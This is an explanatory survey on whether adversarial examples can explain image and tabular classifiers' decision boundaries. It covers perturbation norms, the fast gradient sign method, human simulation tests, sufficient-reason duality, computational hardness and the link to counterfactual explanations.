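# Adversarial Examples as Explanations of a Model's Decision Boundary

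## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and what it means to understand a model

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input to a machine-learning model, often a photograph. Someone has searched for an alteration that changes the model's answer but not the answer a person would consider right. Most research treats such inputs as a security problem, but some researchers have proposed showing them to people as explanations. A model's decision boundary separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another, and a small change that switches the answer shows one place where that boundary lies. A person who sees such places might learn what the model responds to.

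### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "approved" or "rejected" for a loan application. It computes a score for every class and chooses the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, work through a case with 1,000 classes. If one class scores 10 and the other 999 score 0, the first class has a probability of 95.7%. If its score falls to 3.8 and the score of a second class rises to 6.2, their probabilities become 2.9% and 32.1%. The classifier now chooses the second class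 because its score is the highest, even though its probability is well below 50%.

A class's margin is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) states that a classifier stops assigning a class once that class's margin drops to zero or below. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which this switch happens.

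When an input has only two numbers, the decision boundary can be drawn as a line on paper. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a toy loan classifier that uses salary and number of pets. It approves applications above the line and rejects those below it. One rejected applicant close to the line could cross it by earning €1,000 more or by buying two more pets. Although the second option is not useful financial advice, it shows that the number of pets can change the decision, which the classifier's accuracy figures would not show. Real inputs are much larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and nobody can draw a boundary in that many dimensions, so people can only probe it by finding inputs on either side.

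### Perturbations and adversarial examples

The perturbation is the difference between the original input and the altered one. Researchers usually measure its size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for testing robustness, also implements L0, which counts how many values changed.

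These norms can rank the same changes very differently. Suppose the values in the 224-by-224 image again run from 0 to 1. Shifting all 150,528 of them by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 3.9. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 instead gives a size of 1 under both norms. The shift of the whole image is therefore nearly four times larger than the single-value change by L2, but a hundred times smaller by L-infinity. To compare images of different sizes, Woods and colleagues divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values. On that scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the change from an all-black image to an all-white one. They estimate that a viewer would generally not notice a perturbation of around 0.013. None of these measures captures perception directly, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which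 builds attacks for all three norms, acknowledges that no distance metric matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

An untargeted adversarial example makes the model give any wrong answer. A targeted one makes it give a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. The simplest search for either uses the gradient, a list that records, for each value in the input, how fast the model's loss would rise if that value went up a little. (The loss is a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from a given label.) Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

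x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the right label)

Every value in the input *x* moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss for the correct label, so the perturbation's L-infinity size is ε. The targeted version uses the loss for the label the attacker wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Repeating the step many times with a smaller ε usually finds a smaller total perturbation, because the search can follow the curves of the model's scores.

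The last clause of the definition, that a person would say the right answer has not changed, has no formula. If you change a picture of a 1 enough towards a 7, it becomes a picture of a 7, and the model's new answer is correct. The norm only loosely approximates this human judgement.

The most common way to explain a classifier's answer is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the input said to have mattered most. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu et al., 2022), a survey of explanation methods for search engines, describes this family of methods as the most popular. Two that come up often are LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's answers, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's weights as importance scores. Grad-CAM works back from a class score to one of the network's later layers, where it measures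 how much each region of the image contributed to that score.

Both methods produce a heatmap over the original picture. The heatmap may mark a dog's muzzle as important without showing what about the muzzle mattered or what would have changed the answer. An adversarial example is an input, so anyone with access to the model can run it and see the answer change.

### Understanding the model, the task and the errors

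"Understanding a model" is vague enough that two studies can both claim to measure it and be measuring different things. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the measures in 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and knew of no quantitative measure of behaviour that fell outside the following scheme:

- *f* is the true labelling, which gives the right answer for every input.
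- *g* is the model, which gives the model's answer for every input.
- *z* marks the model's errors: *z*(x) is 1 where *f*(x) and *g*(x) differ, and 0 where they agree.

A person has an approximation of each, which Chen and colleagues write as *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ: what the person takes the right answer to be, what they expect the model to answer, and where they expect it to go wrong. Understanding is the closeness of the approximation to the real thing. Since nobody can look up *g*ᴴ in a person's head, an experimenter samples it by asking what the model will answer on some input and marking the reply against *g*. Perfect understanding in this sense is 100% accuracy, and it requires no knowledge of the network's layers or weights. (Chen and colleagues call *f* the "task decision boundary" and *g* the "model decision boundary", although both are whole functions. The decision boundary in the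 narrower sense is the place where *g* switches, and to know *g* is to know where that place lies and which answer holds on each side.)

Chen and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two lines on a plane, and adding numbers makes it easier to check. Suppose the inputs are the points of a square, 10 units by 10. The true boundary is a vertical line down the middle, with positive points to its left and negative points to its right. The model has instead learned a diagonal boundary from the bottom left corner to the top right, and it classifies points above the diagonal as positive and points below it as negative. The two lines cross at the centre of the square, and the model is wrong everywhere in the two triangles between them, which together cover a quarter of the area.

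A person who knows the solid line perfectly, and nothing else, can correctly predict that the model will call the points (3, 8) and (7, 9) both positive. The model is right about the first point and wrong about the second. The solid line doesn't show this difference, so the person's complete knowledge of *g* gives them no knowledge of *f* or *z*.

The reverse case matters just as much for experiments. Someone who knows only the dashed line and assumes that the model is always right will predict the model's answer correctly on three quarters of the sheet. That looks like a fair grasp of the model, even though the person used no information about it.

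How much a person already knows of *f* depends on the task. In what Chen and colleagues call emulation tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, human labels define the right answer, so people already know *f* and can identify an error as soon as they see the model's answer. In discovery tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting reoffending, people do not know *f* well. An adversarial example comes from *g* and consists of two similar inputs to which the model gives different answers. Only a person who can tell what the right answer was can also recognise an error in it. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation computed from *g* alone cannot improve a person's grasp of *f* or *z* unless the person has some relevant intuition. People also differ in which of the three they care about. A doctor mostly cares about *f*, a refused loan applicant may care more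 about *g* and *z*, and an auditor has to check whether *g* and *z* comply with the law.

### Measuring a person's grasp of the model

According to Chen and colleagues, studies of explanations most often test people's grasp of *f*. In these studies, participants see the model's answer with an explanation and make the final decision themselves, and the experimenter marks that decision against the truth. An adversarial explanation is meant to convey *g*, which three other designs test. The simplest is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's answer on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed it as a general test of explanations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and stipulated that the person must match the model's output "regardless of the true output". For example, one of the networks that Woods and colleagues trained classified a tightly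 cropped photograph of a Cairn terrier as a lighter, so a person in a forward simulation test on that photograph would have to answer "lighter" to be marked correct.

The test is easy to design badly. In its original form, people see an explanation of the same input whose answer they have to predict, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations give that answer away. LIME's output, for instance, includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal instead explain one set of inputs and test people on another. They also balance the test set between inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong, so a person who knows only the dashed line scores 50%, the level of guessing, instead of 75%. They first measure how each participant does with unexplained examples, so that what people learn from the examples alone does not count as an effect of the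 explanation.

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees the model's answer on an input and then predicts its answer on an altered version. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally used the term for a different task, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a desired answer. Hase and Bansal replaced this with prediction on ready-made edits, because collecting and grading people's own proposed changes does not scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adopts their version for explanations from language models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports simulation tests with both people and language models as predictors. Counterfactual simulation is the measure closest to adversarial examples, since the person has to judge whether a given change moves the input across the decision boundary.

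*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) measures understanding with the task that Hase and Bansal set aside, editing an input to change the model's answer. The study uses classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guess the classifier's label, then have three minutes to rewrite the review so that the classifier's confidence in that label falls, and they see the confidence update as they type. The rewritten review must describe the same stay, so participants can change "My husband and I" to "We" but can't add a complaint about unfriendly staff. An edit that switches the label under these rules is an adversarial example made by hand.

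Arora and colleagues measure how far edits lower the classifier's confidence and how many reviews switch label, alongside ordinary simulation accuracy. They argue that editing is the more sensitive measure, because someone who has learned two or three of the classifier's associations can already use them in an edit, while predicting a label requires knowing how the classifier combines many influences. But a participant who edits very well using a few trigger words may still be unable to predict how the classifier would label the next review, so better editing does not necessarily mean better forward simulation.

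### Where the proposal came from

Early work used adversarial examples to study a network's internals rather than as explanations in themselves. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) criticises interpretability research for dealing mainly with correct predictions and seldom asking why a network had made an error. Adversarial examples supply such errors in any quantity. *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (2020) notes that this line of work analysed the network's feature maps or saliency maps.

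Ross and Doshi-Velez came closer to the later idea of adversarial examples as explanations while testing a defence. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on large input gradients, so that small changes to the input would affect the predictions less. When they attacked these classifiers with images of digits, the altered images often came to resemble the attack's target digit. In a pilot study with 11 people, participants were more likely to accept the target as the best label for these images than for images made against other models. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) also reports the pilot and quotes one participant, who said the changes felt "more intentional". The study was small, and it asked participants to judge how the images looked, not to predict what a classifier would do.

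Woods and colleagues turned the observation into a proposal in 2019, which they called "adversarial explanations". They argue that saliency methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM use a linear approximation of the network, whereas an adversarial search follows its actual, nonlinear behaviour. If training makes the network robust, meaning that small perturbations rarely change its answer, a person should be able to make sense of the changes that do. In their leading example, a human operator compares a chest X-ray showing a possible lung nodule with a version altered so that the network either no longer detects the nodule or detects it more strongly. Elliott and colleagues reached a similar position the same year from counterfactual explanations, statements such as "your income was £30,000; at £45,000 you would have got the loan". They argue that, for a classifier, these are the same thing as adversarial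 perturbations. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, use one search both to explain errors and to test robustness, but they hold that adversarial and counterfactual changes differ in intent and structure.

An adversarial explanation is a change to an input, found by adversarial search and shown to a person to convey what the model responds to. It need not be an adversarial example in the strict sense. Woods and colleagues often allow changes so large that the right answer arguably changes too, because people can't learn from a change they can't see.

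Separate research uses nearly the same term for a kind of deception. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, define an "adversarial explanation attack" as one in which the attacker leaves the input, the model and its wrong answer unchanged but rewrites the accompanying explanation to keep the user's trust. In their study of more than 200 people, participants trusted wrong answers with such explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) covers attacks that alter the input to change a model's explanation but not its answer. Both kinds of attack manipulate the explanation, whereas an adversarial explanation in the sense of Woods and colleagues is meant to describe the model accurately.

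### The argument in four premises

Woods and colleagues include a photograph of a sandwich that a search has pushed towards the class "donut". A hole has begun to appear where the bun had a wrinkle. The case for showing people such pictures rests on four claims.

1. **The example truly shows where the model's answer changes.** The search must really have carried the input to the point where "donut" beats "sandwich", and the alteration on display must be what did it.
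2. **A person can see and describe the change.** "There is a hole in the bun" is such a description. For a faint pattern spread over 150,528 values there may be none.
3. **The person can extend the change correctly to other inputs.** Someone who concludes that a hole pushes the model towards "donut" is making a guess about bagels, tyres and every other sandwich, on the strength of one photograph.
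4. **So the person's predictions of the model improve.** They should do better at forward simulation, counterfactual simulation or editing than they would have done without the example.

Anyone who can run the model can check the first claim without participants. The next two concern people, specifically whether their words for a change match what *g* is sensitive to. Even if the earlier claims hold, the improvement in prediction needs its own test, because the example has to tell people something they would not have assumed. Most people already expect a classifier to be more likely to label a picture a donut if it has a hole in the middle. If the classifier does behave this way, their predictions were right before they saw the example.

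## What one adversarial example establishes about a boundary, and what it does not

If a model classifies the original photograph as "sandwich" and the altered one as "donut", its classification must change somewhere on the straight line between the two inputs. The distance from the original to the decision boundary is therefore at most the size of the perturbation. Both conclusions hold regardless of how the perturbation was found or whether a person can see it.

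An adversarial example doesn't show whether the visible part of the change was enough to change the label, because a search that opens a hole in the bun may also add a faint pattern to the plate and the background. To test the hole alone, one can restore the original pixels everywhere else and run the model again. If the model labels the image "sandwich" again, then a caption such as "the hole turned it into a donut" is false of this model, even though the adversarial example is genuine.

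### A straight boundary

A model with a straight boundary gives away the most. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, computes the score 2*a* − *b* − 1, and answers yes when the score is above zero. At the point (3, 1) the score is 4. The weights, the numbers that multiply the inputs, are (2, −1). The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against them, and each unit of movement then lowers it by the length of the weights, √5 or about 2.24. The boundary is therefore 4 ÷ 2.24, or about 1.79, away by the L2 norm, and the smallest change that reaches it is

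−(4/5) · (2, −1) = (−1.6, 0.8)

The change leads to the point (1.4, 1.8), where the score is exactly zero. Any further step in that direction makes the answer no.

A person who sees only the input and this change, but knows that the model is linear, can work out the whole boundary from this one example. The two parts of the change are in the ratio −2 to 1, so the weights must be in the ratio 2 to −1. The boundary passes through (1.4, 1.8) at a right angle to the change, so it is the line *b* = 2*a* − 1. The person then knows the model's answer on every possible input. Only the scale of the scores remains unknown, since 4*a* − 2*b* − 2 has the same boundary. The person could work this out only because they already knew that the boundary was a straight line.

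### A curved boundary

Most neural networks have curved boundaries, but part of the linear result still holds. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the line from an input to the closest point on any smooth boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. Their proof uses a ball centred on the input and just large enough to touch the boundary. The line is a radius of this ball, so it is perpendicular to the tangent plane that the ball and the boundary share where they touch. The closest crossing therefore gives one point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces there, but it does not show how the boundary curves away from that point.

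For example, suppose a model answers yes inside a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0) and no outside it. It answers no at (10, 0). The closest point on the boundary is (5, 0), so the search lowers the first number by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. Someone who treats the boundary as straight will wrongly conclude that the model answers yes whenever the first number is below 5, and that the second number is irrelevant. The model answers yes at (4, 0) but no at (4, 4), which is 5.66 from the centre.

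More examples reveal more of the boundary's shape, but slowly when inputs have many values. Dissanayake and Dutta take a model whose yes region is smooth and convex (without dents) and calculate how well the tangent planes from *n* closest crossings reproduce it. The share of inputs on which the reconstruction and the model disagree shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*d* − 1)), where *d* is the number of values in an input. With two values, ten times as many examples reduce the disagreement about a hundredfold. With 21 values, it takes about a thousand times as many examples just to halve it. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, halving it would require multiplying the number of examples by a number with more than 22,000 digits.

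That last figure exaggerates the difficulty for a person. The calculation counts every possible input equally, and nearly every possible set of 150,528 pixel values looks like static. Predicting the model's answers only on photographs is much easier. But few networks have convex regions, and Dissanayake and Dutta point out that dents require a denser set of examples.

They also describe a mistake by earlier researchers, who trained copies of a model on its counterfactual explanations and treated each one as an ordinary member of its new class. Training tends to keep a boundary some distance from the examples, so the copies' boundaries ended up in the wrong place. Dissanayake and Dutta trained their copies to treat these points as lying near the boundary, and those copies agreed with the original model more often on all four datasets they tried. People could easily make the same mistake with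 the altered sandwich, which is a borderline donut and a poor guide to what the model treats as a typical one.

### Flips and sufficient reasons

When a model's inputs are separate facts, such as whether an applicant owns a home, logic describes its decisions better than geometry does. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose present values guarantee the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. A flip is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the answer while all other features stay the same. Either kind of set is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from qualifying. Below, "sufficient reason" always means a minimal one.

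Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that, for any input, the sufficient reasons and the minimal flips determine each other. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every minimal flip, and the same holds with the two terms swapped. Logicians call such a set a minimal hitting set, and the relation hitting-set duality.

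Suppose a model computes "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", and all three are true in the input. Keeping *a* and *b* true guarantees the output, and so does keeping *c* true, so the sufficient reasons are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}. Flipping the output requires making *c* and at least one of *a* and *b* false, so the minimal flips are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}. The minimal sets that contain at least one variable from each flip are {*c*} and {*a*, *b*}, which are the sufficient reasons again.

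A person who sees one adversarial example sees only one of the flips. Suppose it is {*a*, *c*}. The person can be sure that every sufficient reason contains *a* or *c*. But the simpler model "*a* or *c*" has the same flip at this input and ignores *b*. To tell the two models apart, the person would also need to know whether changing *b* and *c* together flips the output.

An earlier paper with a similar title, *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), proves a different theorem, about rules that hold for every input rather than for one particular input. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a certain answer, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees some other answer. The theorem states that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. For example,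 in a model that decides whether a diner should wait for a table, an estimated wait of over 60 minutes guarantees a no, so every rule that guarantees a yes has to include a wait of 60 minutes or less. An adversarial example is constructed by taking the counterexample closest to a given input and copying the remaining features from that input. As *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) points out, the 2019 result concerns these general rules. The duality for a single input came a year later.

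The 2019 paper also includes a small experiment with a network that distinguished handwritten fives from sixes. The search could change only a patch of 20 black-or-white pixels in a picture of a five. The only counterexample turned all 20 white, and the network then answered "6". By duality, any single black pixel in the patch was enough to keep the answer "5". Someone who saw only the altered picture might well have wrongly assumed that the network needed all 20 pixels to recognise a five.

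Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, connect the duality to ordinary adversarial examples, which stay within a chosen distance of the input. They prove that the duality still holds if all the definitions ignore inputs beyond that distance. They also show that the features changed by an adversarial example always form a flip, though often not a minimal one. This severely limits what pixel noise can establish. If a perturbation changes all 150,528 values, it supports only the trivial conclusion that every sufficient reason contains at least one of them.

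One adversarial example can disprove the claim that a set of features is a sufficient reason for a model's answer, meaning that every input sharing those values gets the same answer. Suppose someone claims that the muzzle in a photograph is enough to make the model answer "dog". An adversarial example that changes the answer without altering any pixel of the muzzle refutes that claim. Confirming it requires an exact search that finds no exception. Huang and Marques-Silva do this by freeing one feature at a time and checking whether an adversarial example appears, which takes at most one check per feature. But each check can require a lot of computation, and they report that earlier exact methods could explain only networks with a few tens of units.

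### Inferences that one example does not support

Consider a model with a single input number that answers yes only when the number is between 3 and 5. An input of 1 gets a no. A search raises it to 3.1, where the answer is yes. A person who sees this might draw any of these conclusions, and all of them are wrong:

1. Going further in the same direction keeps the new answer. In fact an input of 6 gets a no.
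2. The new answer survives small disturbances. If the number slips from 3.1 to 2.95, the answer is no again.
3. The same change works for other inputs. An input of 2.95 is much closer to the yes region than 1 is, but adding 2.1 carries it to 5.05, past the far edge. An input of 7 has to go down, not up.
4. No other change would have worked. An input of 1 can also jump to 4.7, and an input of 4, which gets a yes, can lose it by moving one unit either way. One search might return 3 and suggest that low numbers fail, while another might return 5 and suggest that high numbers do.

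*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) discusses the first three of these readings using a loan application. A bank refuses a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn more and save for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough (monotonicity), and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more (stability of the counterfactual). She may also assume that the same advice would work for similar applicants (stability around the input). Günther and colleagues argue that people naturally read explanations this way, but they have not measured how often people do and leave user studies to future work.

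They do show that ordinary models can violate these assumptions. They trained a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, to predict from Californian census data whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. In their example, one change switched the prediction to high income, but increasing the weekly working hours a little further switched it back. Small changes to the other values could also switch the prediction back. A person who received only the explanation could not tell whether the model behaved like this or had a simple boundary.

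Günther and colleagues also prove a more general result about counterfactual explanations. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be, judged by how freely the remaining functions can still fit arbitrary answers on a random sample of inputs. A counterfactual explanation is not informative if it has no guaranteed region of stability around either itself or the original input, and adding monotonicity alone does not change this. For any finite set of other inputs and any answers assigned to them, some continuous function gives those answers and also agrees with the counterfactual explanation. Adding a region in which the new answer is guaranteed to hold makes the explanation informative, although the region may be too small to be useful.

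This result allows the model to be any continuous function, but trained models are usually much better behaved. The linear example is the opposite extreme, where one change revealed the whole boundary. How much a person can learn from a single adversarial example therefore depends heavily on what they can safely assume about the model beforehand, and the example does not supply those assumptions.

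The explanation cards of the title are meant to supply part of what is missing. According to one card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant should open a savings account and raise the savings to 100 DM. The card's advice stays valid for any larger amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision. Another card, for income prediction, guarantees the changed prediction only as long as the person's education does not go beyond a master's degree. Günther and colleagues could read these limits from the thresholds along the tree's branches. A neural network has no such list of thresholds, so attaching similar limits to an adversarial photograph requires testing the surrounding inputs.

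Stability can fail because of features that the explanation omits. Huang and Marques-Silva use a model with three inputs that outputs yes when *x*₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4*x*₁ is at least *x*₂ + *x*₃. The model outputs no for (0.2, 1, 1), and raising *x*₁ to 0.5 changes the output to yes. If *x*₂ then increases from 1 to 1.1, the output changes back to no. An explanation that reported only the change in *x*₁ would not have shown that *x*₂ mattered.

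There is some evidence that adversarial examples for image classifiers lie in unusual regions of the input space. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance to the boundaries in many directions around adversarial and ordinary inputs, and recorded which classes lay beyond them. The surroundings of the two kinds of input were dissimilar, so exploring the neighbourhood of an adversarial example may reveal little about the neighbourhood of an ordinary photograph. He and colleagues tested only a few attacks, including one of their own designed to produce examples whose new classification survived small further perturbations. Researchers can therefore search for stable examples, but the usual search for the smallest change stops as soon as it crosses a boundary.

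### Many crossings for one input

There are usually many ways to change an input so that a real model's answer flips. The 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues lists every minimal change that does this for every input in six datasets, using ensembles of small decision trees. The average number of such changes per input ranges from 2.0 on a lending dataset to 66.8 on a German credit dataset. A person who sees one of them for a German credit applicant has, on average, not seen about 66 others.

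In another experiment, they trained a tree ensemble to distinguish real handwritten digits from digits made by an image generator. For a real 6, they marked every pixel that could change the classifier's answer on its own, and many of these pixels lay along the edge of the picture, far from the digit. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use them as a sign of a fake. A single flip would probably not have revealed this, because one changed pixel at the edge could pass for a fluke.

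*Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by showing many inputs at once. A generative model produces a grid of variations on a misclassified image, and colours show how the classifier labels each one, so a viewer can see part of the boundary. In one case, Zeng and colleagues found three routes from a 4 to a 9, which varied the tightness of the loop, its size and the straightness of the line. An adversarial search would normally have returned only one of these. They present case studies but don't test whether the grid helps viewers predict the classifier's labels, and viewers see only the variations that the generator can produce.

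### How the distance and the search choose the crossing

With so many crossings available, something has to decide which one a person sees. Usually it is the researcher's choice of distance. For the linear model above, with its single straight boundary and the input (3, 1), different measures give different smallest changes. (The L1 norm, which the table includes, adds up the sizes of all the changes.)

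| Distance | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Point reached |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−1.6, +0.8) | (1.4, 1.8) |
| L-infinity | (−1.33, +1.33) | (1.67, 2.33) |
| L1 | (−2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| L0 | (−2, 0) or (0, +4) | (1, 1) or (3, 5) |

All of these answers describe the same model correctly. But a person who uses the size of a change to judge an input's importance will conclude from the L2 answer that *a* matters twice as much as *b*, from the L-infinity answer that they matter equally, and from the L1 answer that *b* is irrelevant. The choice of units also affects the answer. If someone records *b* in units a tenth of the size, so that 1 becomes 10, the smallest L2 change is almost entirely in *a*. This matters less for images, where every value has the same scale, than for loan applications that mix ages with incomes.

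Which features can change a model's output also depends on the size of the neighbourhood searched. Huang and Marques-Silva's three-input model outputs yes at (1, 1, 1). Within an L1 distance of 1, only changes that involve *x*₁ can alter that output, so *x*₁ alone is a sufficient reason for it. A change of slightly more than 2 in *x*₂ or *x*₃ alone also changes the output. With no limit on distance, any of the three features can change the output alone, so the only sufficient reason consists of all three. The claim that the model relies on *x*₁ is therefore true within a distance of 1 but misleading when the neighbourhood is large enough to include these other changes.

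The adversarial example found also depends on the search algorithm. Suppose the score of the model that answers yes between 3 and 5 climbs slowly from the threshold at 3 to a peak at 4.6, then drops steeply back to the threshold at 5. For an input of 4.5, the nearest crossing is at 5, half a unit away. But a gradient search moves in the direction that lowers the score locally, which at 4.5 is left, so it travels 1.5 units and finds the crossing at 3. The result is a genuine adversarial example but not the nearest one, so if the boundary is curved, the change is not guaranteed to meet it at a right angle.

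### The cost of finding the nearest crossing

A better search could avoid that mistake, but there are strong reasons to doubt that any fast method can always do so for neural networks. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study how hard it is to decide whether changing at most *k* inputs can change a model's answer, when every input is zero or one. This is easy for a linear classifier, because one can rank the inputs by how far changing each would move the score towards the boundary, then change them in that order. It is also easy for a decision tree, because one can count the changes needed to reach each endpoint of the tree.

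The problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a standard type that replaces negative values with zero. A method that solved it quickly in every case could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. According to Barceló and colleagues, finding the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer, is even harder for these networks. This is one practical argument for showing people changes that alter the answer instead.

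Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect such results for many types of model in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Combining models generally makes the problem hard, even when each one is a simple linear classifier. The difficulty can also depend on the choice of distance. For a classifier that gives a continuous input the majority label of its nearest stored examples, finding the smallest change is easy under the L2 norm but NP-complete under L1.

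Finding a change that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Artelt and colleagues study a common formulation that minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the distance between the model's output and the desired one. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, they prove that no fast method can guarantee a sum within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum, unless all NP-complete problems can also be solved quickly. The same holds for ensembles of trees and for nearest-neighbour models.

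These are worst-case results, mostly for inputs with a limited set of values, and they do not show that typical searches on photographs do badly. For continuous inputs the question is largely open, and Artelt and colleagues note that it is often unclear how close gradient searches come to the true minimum. A researcher with an adversarial photograph can say that this change switches the model's answer, but usually cannot rule out that a smaller change would too.

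A guarantee of finding the closest change may not be very useful for explanation. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking instead for a change with other useful properties. Woods and colleagues already do this by letting the perturbation grow until a person can see it.

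## How adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations

An algorithm that finds a small change to fool an image classifier can also find what a refused loan applicant would have to change to be approved. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people affected by automated decisions understand them, contest them or get better ones next time. They pointed out that researchers on adversarial examples already had the necessary algorithms, and called the smallest change that switches a classifier's answer "a counterfactual by a different name". If that is literally true, every study of counterfactual explanations is also direct evidence about adversarial examples used as explanations.

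### The shared objective

To find a counterfactual for an input *x*, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(*x*′) − *y*′)² + d(*x*, *x*′)

The first part is the loss. It compares f(*x*′), the model's score for the altered input, with *y*′, the score the person wants, and it is zero when the two match. The second part, d, is the distance between the altered input and the original. With the loss alone, any input with the wanted score would do, however remote. With the distance alone, the best choice would be to change nothing. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two. (Many later papers attach the weight to the distance instead, which expresses the same trade-off.)

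The linear model with the score 2*a* − *b* − 1 shows the effect of the weight λ. The input (3, 1) scores 4 and the boundary is at 0, so let *y*′ be 0 and let the distance be the squared L2 norm. With λ at 1, the best change is (−1.33, +0.67), which lowers the score only to 0.67, so the answer is still yes. With λ at 100, the score falls to 0.008. As λ grows further, the change approaches (−1.6, +0.8), the smallest one that reaches the boundary. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ in steps until the score is close enough to *y*′.

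The DeepFool attack estimates where the decision boundary is by treating the model as linear around the input, moves the input there, and repeats this until the model's answer changes. On this model, its first step is also (−1.6, +0.8), so we can't tell from those two numbers alone whether an attacker or a bank ran the search.

Researchers who study adversarial examples and those who study counterfactual explanations tend to measure distance differently. For counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues suggest the L1 norm, with the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. A €1,000 change in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. Minimizing the L1 norm also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to put into a sentence.

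### How closely the results agree

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared Wachter's counterfactual search with two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and the one Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For a model that is roughly linear around the input, they prove an upper bound on the distance between the counterfactual and the adversarial example. The bound depends on the weights chosen for the methods and on how steeply the score changes, and it tightens as the original score gets closer to the wanted one. Likewise, in the linear example with λ at 1, the distance between the results of Wachter's search and DeepFool falls from 0.30 for an input that scores 4 to 0.07 for an input that scores 1.

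Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the counterfactual methods and attacks on records of 48,842 people in an income dataset, 10,000 criminal defendants and 1,000 German credit applicants. The models were logistic regressions, which have straight boundaries, and small neural networks. For each input, they measured how closely a counterfactual method's ranking of the feature changes matched an attack's. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

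Wachter's search, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack follow gradients, while another counterfactual method and another attack search through a generative model so that their results resemble real data. The average correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the counterfactual method and the attack used the same kind of search, and between 0.52 and 0.86 when they used different kinds. The correlation therefore depended more on how the methods searched than on whether they were designed to explain or to attack.

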